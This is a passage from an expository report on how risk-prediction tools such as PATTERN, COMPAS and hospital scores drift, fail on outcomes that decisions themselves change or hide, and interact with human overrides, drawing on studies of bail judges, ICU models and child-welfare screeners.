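The developers originally fitted PATTERN to people released between 2009 and 2013, so its ranking lost little accuracy over six to ten years. The latest figures are slightly lower than the first, but the lowest, for violent offenses by women, is based on only 285 cases and has a margin of error of nearly ±.03.

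In the latest test, the three-year follow-up for people released in fiscal 2019 ended between October 2021 and September 2022, so much of it fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. On the men's general scale, the AUC was .750 after one year and .775 after three. The National Institute of Justice cautions that the developers designed PATTERN to predict three-year outcomes, which may explain the rise. Still, there is no sign that the pandemic made the ranking less accurate.

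But PATTERN has not been tested on a population that changed as much as Chicago's young people did when arrests there halved. About 45% of the fiscal 2019 group were arrested or returned to prison within three years, and the reviewers describe the group as generally similar to earlier ones.

### The errors that the review found

In the fall of 2020, two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, examined the data and computer code behind PATTERN. Their first important discovery was a set of errors unrelated to changing conditions. The published scoring instructions gave the wrong points for three items and the wrong boundary between two risk categories, the National Institute of Justice reported in January 2021.

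They also found that the developers had defined several factors differently from the prison staff who scored them. The developers had used a person's age at release, for example, while staff used age at assessment. The developers had also counted each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate work program. These mismatches existed from the day the tool came into use, and a weight fitted to one definition may not suit the other.

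The consultants corrected the data and fitted the tool again, and 37 of its 60 weights changed. They then used the old and new versions to score everyone who was in federal custody on a single day. The two versions put 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women in different risk categories. Of the men, 5,130 crossed the line between low and medium risk, which affects how much credit toward early release a prisoner can earn.

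Yet the two versions had about the same AUC. A tool can therefore change how thousands of people are treated without any noticeable change in its overall ability to rank them. The consultants found the problem because they checked the code and the scoring forms, and a review that only recalculated the AUC could have missed it.

The department first fixed the mistakes in the scoring forms. Correcting the weights took much longer than finding the errors, and the department did not adopt the refitted version until April 2022, about a year and a half after the consultants began. At the same time, the attorney general raised the boundary between low and medium risk on the general scales so that more prisoners could earn the extra credit. This changed the meaning of "low risk" but not the prisoners or the accuracy of the scores.

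The reviews have also come less often than once a year, appearing in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still named the August 2024 review as the most recent. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists no later review of PATTERN. GAO nevertheless concluded that the department had met its yearly duty.

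The next review matters more than the earlier ones because it will be the first to include people whom staff scored before release. It will cover people released from October 2019 to September 2020, and PATTERN came into use in January 2020. Every earlier test calculated scores retrospectively from old records. Some of the people scored before release may have left prison early because of their scores.

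### What a stable AUC leaves open about PATTERN

PATTERN gives each prisoner a point total and a risk category rather than a probability. The categories clearly separate people with different risks. Among men released in fiscal 2019, 9.6% of those rated minimum risk on the general scale reoffended within three years, compared with 31.4% of those rated low, 58.9% of those rated medium and 77.5% of those rated high.

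If crime fell and all four rates halved, the categories would stay in the same order, but 39% of the high-risk group would reoffend, close to the low-risk group's rate today. That difference would matter to a warden deciding whether to release someone early. To check for such a change, reviewers would have to compare each category's rate with the rate for earlier prisoners, using the same category boundaries.

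The reviews test whether the same score means the same risk across racial and ethnic groups. In the latest one, the National Institute of Justice compared people with equal scores and estimated how much each group's reoffending rate differed from the rate for White people. The table gives these differences in percentage points. A negative number means PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to White people's.

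| Group | Men, general | Women, general | Men, violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9 | −2.1 |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4 |

The figure for Asian women comes from only 96 people, and the differences for Asian and Native American men on the violent scale could be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant but vary in direction. PATTERN overpredicts general recidivism by Black men but underpredicts their violent recidivism.

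The reviewers say the overprediction for Black women worsened, from 6.9 points among people released in fiscal 2018 to 7.9 points among those released a year later. The sample included 1,237 Black women, so a one-point change could easily be due to chance. The differences also existed in the data used to develop the tool, so its age does not explain most of them.

This test compares each group with White people, so the differences in the table would stay the same if PATTERN began to overpredict everyone's risk by the same amount. A similar test in Chicago would have missed most of the overprediction there, because it affected every racial and ethnic group.

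It is possible to reduce the differences between groups at little cost in ranking. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, refitted the tool by choosing the weights that minimize

prediction error + λ × F

Here F measures how much reoffending rates differ between racial groups among people with the same score, and λ sets how much weight the fitting gives to reducing that difference. The researchers also required predicted risk to rise with a more serious criminal history and fall with participation in rehabilitation programs. The refitted scores were better calibrated within groups, and the overall AUC fell only from .78 to .77.

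This repair also depends on stationarity. The new weights remove the differences found in past data, but those differences can return if policing or crime changes more for one group than for another.

### Tools that stay unchanged for years

No law requires yearly reviews of most tools. Montana and colleagues report that agencies commonly go ten years or more without updating a risk tool. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency, for instance, developed an instrument in 2003 to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court, and used it without an update until 2020. The gap between the two generations in the Chicago study was 6 to 17 years, so a tool that old could easily be as outdated as the Chicago models. Whether the New York tool was that outdated depends on how much defendants' behavior changed. The comparison is also limited because the New York tool predicted missed court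 dates, while the Chicago models predicted arrest.

Evidence from people with convictions also suggests that risk rankings are more stable across samples than absolute risk. Static-99R is a ten-item scale that predicts whether a man convicted of a sexual offense will commit another. In *Absolute Recidivism Rates Predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R Sex Offender Risk Assessment Tools Vary Across Samples*, Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012) found that higher scores went with higher risk fairly consistently, but men with the same score reoffended at substantially different rates in different samples. An evaluator could therefore say with some confidence that one man was riskier than another, but would need local data to say how likely either was to reoffend.

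Updating a tool takes more than refitting it to the latest data. Montana and colleagues suggest counting recent cases more heavily than old ones, which would let the tool's weights change gradually. They also suggest adding measures of the social conditions that affect a whole generation. But when they added neighborhood census data from several points in each person's childhood, the overprediction did not shrink.

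### People and algorithms on the same cases

A person could in principle notice a fall in crime before the owners of a tool updated it. Experiments in which people and algorithms predict reoffending for the same defendants give some idea of what people would need to do this.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited people online, most of whom presumably had no training in criminal justice, and asked them to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. The participants read a short description of each defendant's age, sex and criminal history. A typical participant was right about 63% of the time, and the participants' majority vote was right 67% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use, was right 65% of the time on the same defendants.

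The untrained people who appeared to match an established tool in this experiment had two advantages that judges rarely have. They learned after every prediction whether they had been right, and nearly half of the defendants reoffended, so anyone who assumed the chances were about even would not be far wrong.

In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and then varied its conditions. People and algorithms again did about equally well under the original conditions, but the algorithms did better on three other datasets. Their lead was especially large when participants received no feedback. The algorithms also did better when the descriptions included more risk factors, which matches the older finding that extra information often fails to make experts more accurate than a rule.

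Feedback probably helps partly because it teaches people the base rate. Where reoffending is rare, participants who never see the outcomes may keep assuming it is common, and so wrongly predict that many people will reoffend. An algorithm fitted to the same population already has the right base rate, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with recognizing dangerous people.

That advantage disappears if the base rate changes after the model is fitted. The Chicago models were in the same position as a participant without feedback, because they kept predicting at an earlier generation's rate. A judge who received prompt and complete results could correct for the change, but real judges wait months or years for results and never learn what the people they kept in jail would have done if released.

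Neither experiment changed the base rate partway through, so the researchers could not measure how quickly people adjust. Montana and colleagues raise the same question about police, prosecutors and judges, and leave it for future research. Researchers could answer part of it by halving the reoffending rate midway through an experiment, without telling participants, and varying how long participants wait for results. They could then compare the participants' forecasts with those of a fixed rule and a regularly updated one, to see how much feedback people need before their ability to adapt makes up for their inconsistency.

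## Outcomes that the decision itself changes or hides

A comparison between a rule and an expert depends on the outcomes used to score them. Goldberg could compare psychologists with a formula because hospitals had already diagnosed the patients, and the psychologists' judgments could not change those diagnoses. Outcomes are harder to interpret once people act on predictions. When doctors treat the patients a rule flags, they may prevent the event it predicted. When judges detain defendants, nobody finds out what those defendants would have done if released. The recorded outcome may also be a proxy, such as arrests for crime or medical bills for illness.

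### When a prediction changes the outcome

A forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather, but a forecast of higher oil prices can make people buy oil and push the price up. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use this contrast in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* to explain why predictions in intensive care are hard to evaluate. These predictions are meant to change treatment, so a useful one also changes the outcome.

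If a warning leads to effective treatment, the predicted event does not happen and the warning looks like a false alarm, as Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described in *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…* (2019).

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model gives 200 hospital patients a 40% risk of septic shock and another 800 a 5% risk, and both figures are correct. Without any warnings, 80 of the first group and 40 of the second go into shock. For a model with only two risk levels, van Amsterdam and colleagues give a simple formula:

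AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model rated high-risk, here 80 of 120. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it rated low-risk, here 760 of 880. The AUC is therefore .77.

Suppose staff treat the flagged patients early, which cuts their risk from 40% to 10%, so only 20 of them go into shock. Sensitivity falls to 20 of 60 and specificity to 760 of 940, so the AUC drops to .57. The model also seems to overestimate the flagged patients' risk fourfold. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might withdraw the model, even though it was helping staff prevent 60 cases of shock.

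Retraining could do the same damage. A model fitted to the new records would give the flagged patients a 10% risk. If staff treat only patients above 20%, they will stop treating this group, and the 60 cases will return.

The opposite error occurs when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer center that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy to spare them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only the patients with the better prognosis. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped.

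Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 500 have fast-growing tumors, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. When the center treats everyone, the model correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%. If the center then stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumors, 100 more of them die within six months. The model's AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

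| Use of the prediction | AUC before | AUC after | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of shock | .77 | .57 | 120 | 60 |
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor prognosis | .60 | .71 | 500 | 600 |

A calibration check would show that something had changed at the cancer center, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group of patients and only 20% survived. But if analysts then lowered the prediction to 20%, it would match outcomes that the model's use had produced, and the case for withholding treatment would look stronger.

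Balcarcel and colleagues describe this cycle with ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. In their hypothetical case, a model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital's doctors will not discover that it could now save these patients.

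Good calibration after deployment isn't reassuring in itself. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old data and the mix of patients stays the same, it remains calibrated in use only if, for every type of patient, the treatment either stays the same or changes without affecting the outcome. Such a model must therefore lose calibration if it improves treatment.

Some of the apparent drift in deployed hospital scores could therefore reflect successful prevention. The veterans' risk score allows a rough check. If its warnings had prevented many hospital stays and deaths, the flagged veterans' share of all such events should have fallen after the health system began using the score in 2019. The share stayed between 47% and 50%, so successful prevention probably explains little of that score's drift.

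The proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic. In simulations, though, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than .1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. Doctors also use some real scores in this way, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment expected to be futile.

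A fair comparison between a doctor and a rule must specify the treatment that each forecast assumes. A doctor who predicts that a patient will recover may be assuming the fluids she is about to give, while the rule estimates the risk under the usual care at the time its developers collected the data. One solution is to predict the outcome under a specified treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. This works best with data from randomized trials. With ordinary records, analysts must assume they know every important reason why some patients got the treatment and others did not.

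To find out whether using a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving randomly chosen care teams access to it, then comparing outcomes for all patients of the teams with and without access. Such a trial can detect harm even when the model's accuracy looks excellent. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the trial may take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### When nobody sees the outcome

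D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. Its records showed repayment only for applicants whom loan officers had approved. D'Amour could check the cases in which the algorithm was stricter than the officers, but not those in which it would have accepted applicants they had rejected, because those applicants had received no loan to repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

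Bail decisions have the same problem. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would also release 700, but only 600 of the same people. Of the 100 defendants whom only the judge released, 40 fail to return to court. The algorithm would have avoided those 40 failures, but it would also have released 100 people whom the judge detained. Its total could be anywhere from 40 fewer failures than the judge's, if none of those 100 would have missed court, to 60 more, if all of them would have.

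The usual shortcut is to assume that the detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded data. Under this assumption, if 10% of those similar people missed court, the algorithm's choices would have led to 30 fewer failures than the judge's. But the judge may have detained these 100 people because of something not recorded in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If more than 40% of them would have missed court, the judge's decisions were better.

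Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way to avoid part of this problem in New York City. Some judges release many more defendants than others, and the courts assign cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 75. The researchers start with the 85 people the lenient judges released, whose behavior is on record, and have the algorithm detain the ten it rates riskiest. They can then compare failures among the remaining 75 with failures among the 75 the strict judges released, without guessing how any detained person would have behaved.

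The algorithm selected people to detain more accurately than the strict judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation of a citywide policy, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

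The comparison with strict judges works only if cases are assigned to judges nearly at random. It also tests the algorithm together with human judgment, because the algorithm chooses only among defendants whom a lenient judge has already decided to release. If lenient judges are good at spotting the most dangerous defendants in person, the algorithm benefits from their skill.

The citywide figures depend on a stronger assumption, because replacing judges entirely would mean releasing some people they now detain. The researchers had to estimate how those people would behave from released defendants with similar records. They also had to assume that defendants would behave the same way if an algorithm made the decisions. Judges may also have aims besides getting defendants back to court, such as preventing violence or reducing racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and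 found that the simulated policy could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, as well as racial disparities in jailing.

Later research supports the finding that some judges make avoidable errors. In a study described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

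A randomized trial can also provide a cleaner comparison. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues analyze a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk tool's recommendations in randomly selected cases. This design can measure exactly how much the recommendations change the judge's accuracy, even though some outcomes remain hidden. The method assumes that the recommendations affect a defendant's behavior only through the judge's decision.

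The accuracy of the tool on its own can only be narrowed to a range. When researchers compare it with a single set of human decisions, D'Amour shows that the width of this range is

(1 + c) × (share of cases in which the human detains and the tool would release)

where c is the cost of a needless detention relative to a failure by someone released. In the example with 1,000 defendants, that share is 10%. If the two errors cost the same, the tool could therefore make anywhere from 100 fewer relevant errors than the judge to 100 more on the disputed cases alone. Data from both arms of a trial can make the range narrower.

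In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the tool alone generally did worse than the judge. This does not contradict the New York result, because the Wisconsin tool was a simple points scale, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues trained a flexible model on local cases. A result for one algorithm may therefore not apply to another, even for the same type of decision.

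Hidden outcomes become more of a problem when conditions change. In January 2020, New York State ended cash bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, so judges had to release some kinds of defendants they had often detained before. Older records contain relatively few outcomes for such defendants. A model fitted to those records would have had to extrapolate to them just when its predictions about them began to matter.

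Hospitals can sometimes avoid the problem by collecting the outcome for everyone. Emergency doctors in Greater Manchester use a score called T-MACS to decide whether a patient with chest pain may be having a heart attack. Patients with a probability below 2% may be able to go home immediately, and a missed heart attack could then go unrecorded. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the initial rollout required two blood tests three hours apart for every patient, whatever the score. The researchers also planned to link the patients to national records of hospital care and deaths. A court cannot collect the outcome for everyone, because it cannot observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

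### When the record measures something else

Courts and hospitals often cannot directly observe the outcome they care about, so they use another in its place. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), for instance, the developers of COMPAS define recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition misses people who commit crimes without being arrested and includes some who are arrested but have committed no crime. *Recidivism* (2026), from the John Jay College Research and Evaluation Center, raises the question of whether the justice system's results can be measured accurately with only its own data.

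A proxy does little harm to a ranking if it misses the same share of cases in every group. But Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* that the relation between arrests and offending can vary with a person's characteristics. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two neighborhoods commit a crime, and that the police arrest one in three offenders in the first neighborhood and two in three in the second, so the arrest rates are 10% and 20%. A rule that predicts arrest accurately will assign people in the second neighborhood twice the risk, and it will appear well calibrated when revalidated against arrest records.

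In this situation, more data can make a rule worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that developers should give an algorithm all the data they have. In the example, adding the neighborhood improves the prediction of arrest but makes the rule assign different risks to people who are equally likely to offend. Testing the rule on new cases would not reveal this, because those cases also record arrests rather than offenses.

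In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

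As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The hospital's doctors, who made the final decisions about enrollment, corrected only a small part of the bias. Retraining the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

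A decision can change the inputs to a rule as well as its outcome. Prins (2019), in *Criminogenic or Criminalized*, followed 503 boys from before any arrest into early adulthood and tested whether arrests and convictions affected their antisocial attitudes, antisocial behavior and number of antisocial friends, all of which risk tools often measure. Prins compared the same boys at different times, and also weighted the data so that boys with and without arrests had similar histories. Arrests and convictions were followed by higher levels of all three, and the effect was larger for arrests than for convictions.

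Arrests were not random, so some unrecorded change in a boy's life could have led both to his arrest and to his new friends. If the effect is real, a high score partly measures what the justice system has already done to a person, and a tool built on people with convictions may be misleading for people who have never been arrested. Palo Alto University's *Criminogenic Risk Assessment* reports that the strongest predictors of a first arrest in the same sample, apart from age, were marijuana use, race and alcohol use, although the estimates were too imprecise to rank the leading factors with confidence.

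When arrests are the proxy for crime, a change in policing can also look like a change in behavior. If the police in the second neighborhood began to arrest one offender in three instead of two in three, arrests there would halve while crime stayed the same. The rule would then predict twice as many arrests as occurred, but its estimates would be no worse as a guide to crime. This may explain part of the cohort bias in Chicago, since policing and behavior both changed between the two generations.

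### How deployed models change later data

A widely used prediction tool can cause the distribution shift that makes it inaccurate. If an arrest raises a person's risk score and a higher score brings closer supervision, the person becomes more likely to be caught for minor offenses, which raises the score again. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) reports a simulation in which a small bias grew over a series of decisions based on risk scores. Testing one decision at a time could miss this growth.

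Researchers have also simulated the effect in intensive care, using data from 130,000 admissions (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). They assumed that doctors would act on a model's predictions and prevent some deaths or kidney injuries, then examined how training on the altered records would affect later models. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that after one round of retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity when its threshold was set to detect 90% of deaths.

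Models also made one another less accurate. A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if developers built it after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury. When a hospital introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Patients whom doctors had treated successfully appeared in the records as severely ill on arrival but with good outcomes, which made severe illness look less dangerous than it was. These losses depend on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatments work, and may be smaller in real hospitals.

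A new tool may also change how staff record data. Van Calster and colleagues note that staff may measure a model's inputs more carefully once they know the model uses them. This is good for patients but can make the predictions less accurate.

An AI adviser that many institutions consult could magnify these effects. One doctor's habits affect the records of that doctor's patients. If thousands of doctors follow the same adviser, records change in the same direction in many hospitals at once, and a developer can no longer find unaffected data by going to another hospital. Widespread deference would also remove the differences between decision-makers that researchers need. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on lenient judges' releases to learn about similar people whom strict judges detained. If every judge followed one algorithm, no judge would be more lenient than another, and researchers could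 not make this comparison.

Real changes in risk could then go unnoticed. Suppose the defendants whom an algorithm rates as riskiest become half as likely to reoffend, perhaps because of a new drug treatment program. If courts detain all of them, there will be no new outcomes to show the improvement, and retraining the algorithm every week will not help.

### What experts learn from the same outcomes

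These problems do not by themselves favor human judgment, because experts learn from the same distorted outcomes. Dawes, Faust and Meehl made this point in their 1989 article with the example of a psychiatrist who predicted at a murder trial that the defendant would be dangerous. The court sentenced the man to death, and he behaved violently on death row, which seemed to confirm the prediction. But he had little left to lose, and might have acted differently if sentenced to prison.

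They also point out that clinicians see an unrepresentative sample of people. Suppose half of the adolescents a clinician examines for delinquency have slightly abnormal brain-wave recordings. The clinician may conclude that such abnormalities are a sign of delinquency. To check, the clinician would need to know how common they are among adolescents who are not delinquent, few of whom come to the clinic.

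Proxies can mislead people in a similar way. A parole officer hears about new arrests but not about unreported crimes. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study left most of the algorithm's bias in place. If a doctor always withholds ECMO from transplant patients, their deaths will make the doctor more confident in the policy, just as the retrained model's prediction falls to 0%.

Anyone who rejects a rule because its outcome data are distorted needs a reason to think the expert's experience is less distorted. Distortion in the expert's experience does not make the rule more accurate, since a rule fitted to records of experts' decisions can inherit their errors. Rules do have the advantage that analysts can sometimes repair them. A doctor cannot repeat twenty years of practice with different feedback, while Obermeyer and colleagues could replace cost with a better measure and refit the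 algorithm.

A person treating the patient, however, may know why an outcome occurred. A nurse who gave a patient fluids after a warning has a reason not to count the patient's recovery as a false alarm, whereas a model fitted without treatment data can't tell a false alarm from a case of shock that treatment prevented. But the nurse can't know which treated patients would have gone into shock without the fluids. Finding that out requires comparable patients who did not receive them.

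## Whether people can tell when a rule no longer applies

Many institutions let staff override a rule by setting aside its prediction in a particular case. This is the usual safeguard against an outdated rule, but it works only if staff can tell which predictions to set aside.

### The broken-leg case

In his 1954 book, Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then said he had just broken his leg, nobody would stick with the equation. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not take into account.

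Grove and Meehl later explained why the broken-leg example is persuasive. Anyone can confirm a fracture, and it keeps nearly everyone at home, whatever else is true of them. The prediction also doesn't depend on a disputed theory. Clinicians' reasons for making an exception seldom have these qualities. A therapist may expect a patient to relapse because the patient secretly resents his father, but the resentment is hard to verify and may have little to do with relapse.

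Some changes in conditions are easier to notice than others. New York's bail reform took effect on a known date, and every judge could know about it. Arrests among young people in Chicago fell over years, and no one could have detected the decline from a single case.

In a 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl proposed testing whether clinicians can recognize exceptions to a rule by giving them its conclusion and letting them override it. In the studies they knew of, clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed the rule. The clinicians saw too many exceptions, so their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. Dawes and his colleagues acknowledged that this research was limited, and suggested that clinicians who overrode the rule less often might gain an advantage, a possibility nobody had properly studied.

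The finding that people override statistical rules too often rested on a handful of studies, including the one in which judges saw the answer Goldberg's rule gave for each MMPI profile. The rule was still right on 70% of those profiles. Such a study can support the finding for rules that still work, but it can't show how people would do with a rule that has stopped working.

### When overriding pays

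When a prediction is a plain yes or no, an override either corrects an error or introduces one. Overrides therefore help if

errors corrected × value of correcting one > errors introduced × cost of introducing one

If all errors matter equally, only the two counts matter. They depend on the rule's accuracy as well as on the person's judgment. Suppose that the rule is right in a share a of cases, and that the person overrides a share w of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. Overrides then raise accuracy if

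(1 − a) × w > a × r

Suppose a hypothetical rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. A doctor overrides 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, so the doctor has some ability to tell them apart. But because right answers are four times as common, the overrides correct 80 errors and introduce 160. If conditions change so that the rule is right in only 600 cases, and the doctor still overrides at the same rates, the overrides correct 160 errors and introduce 120.

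| 1,000 cases | Rule right | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 800 | 80 | 160 | 720 |
| After the change | 600 | 160 | 120 | 640 |
| After the change, new errors hard to spot | 600 | 100 | 120 | 580 |

The doctor's overrides went from harmful to helpful because the rule made more errors to correct, even though the doctor hadn't noticed any change. This doctor's overrides help on balance when the rule is right less than two-thirds of the time. Someone who overrides right and wrong answers at the same rate would help only if the rule were right less than half of the time.

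If the new errors are harder to recognize, as in the last row of the table, the doctor still catches 40% of the 200 old errors but only 10% of the 200 new ones. The overrides then do harm even after the change.

Overrides that lower accuracy can also be justified if some errors are worse than others. Suppose that every error the doctor corrects is a missed disease, every error the doctor introduces is a needless treatment, and a missed disease is three times as bad as a needless treatment. Before the change, the doctor's 80 corrections then prevent as much harm as 240 needless treatments would do, which is more than the harm from the 160 the doctor introduces.

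Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they corrected an error in 9.7% of all decisions and introduced one in 20.8%. At the same rates, their overrides would correct more errors than they introduced if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. The experiment held accuracy at 75%, so it could not show whether people would notice a decline and change how often they override the advice.

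Mishra and colleagues also tested a possible warning sign. Half of the participants saw two further assessments, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the two disagreed. But these participants followed the AI's overall advice more often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong, and corrected 36% of its errors, compared with 42% among the others. The researchers had selected the cars so that disagreement was not a sign of error. People might learn to use the signal in a system where it was.

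### Judges who override a risk score

Courts provide some of the best evidence on overrides by professionals. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. It compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. As in the New York study, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, which helped the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

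On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues, so a court could not have identified them by seniority. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

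The less accurate judges also reacted strongly to individual events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they became more likely to detain other people with low risk scores. The additional detentions made no detectable difference to misconduct. These judges behaved as if risk had risen when it had not, and anyone whose job is to watch for change could make the same mistake.

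Research in other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. In another, measurable differences between patients did not account for most of doctors' departures from a guideline for patients with an irregular heartbeat. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports suggestive evidence that college advisers who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations improved their students' results.

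### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether professionals notice wrong scores. Screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them scores from 1 to 20, based on administrative records, that estimate the risk to the children. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screeners sometimes saw wrong scores. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

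The screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than before, but they did not rely on the scores alone. Among reports that displayed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Of the reports they investigated, more than half of those with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

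Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the county required a supervisor's approval to close a report without investigating. They investigated 66% of all reports with this requirement and 57% of those given it by mistake.

This is the strongest field evidence that people can catch a rule's errors, but here the rule was sound and had received wrong data, and the screeners could still look up the right data. A family's history that the computer had read as zero is much like a broken leg, a definite fact that the prediction had missed. In concept shift, the records are correct but their meaning has changed, so a screener who checked them would find nothing wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged the screeners mainly against the recalculated score, which is also a prediction. The decision to offer services is closer to an independent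 check, but a social worker makes it after visiting the family, and it is not a record of later harm.

People do not always catch errors this well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Most experiments on people working with AI draw their test cases from the same population as the AI's training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) suspected that this made the AI look too good, so they added cases of a kind missing from the training data, for instance by training the AI on older defendants and testing on younger ones. Online participants predicted the behavior of defendants from two datasets, or guessed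 people's professions from short biographies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people and the AI worked separately.

| Task | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR data) | 60.9 | 55.9 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| Defendants (COMPAS data) | 60.0 | 54.5 | 65.5 | 56.1 |
| Professions | 63.5 | 68.4 | 84.1 | 76.6 |

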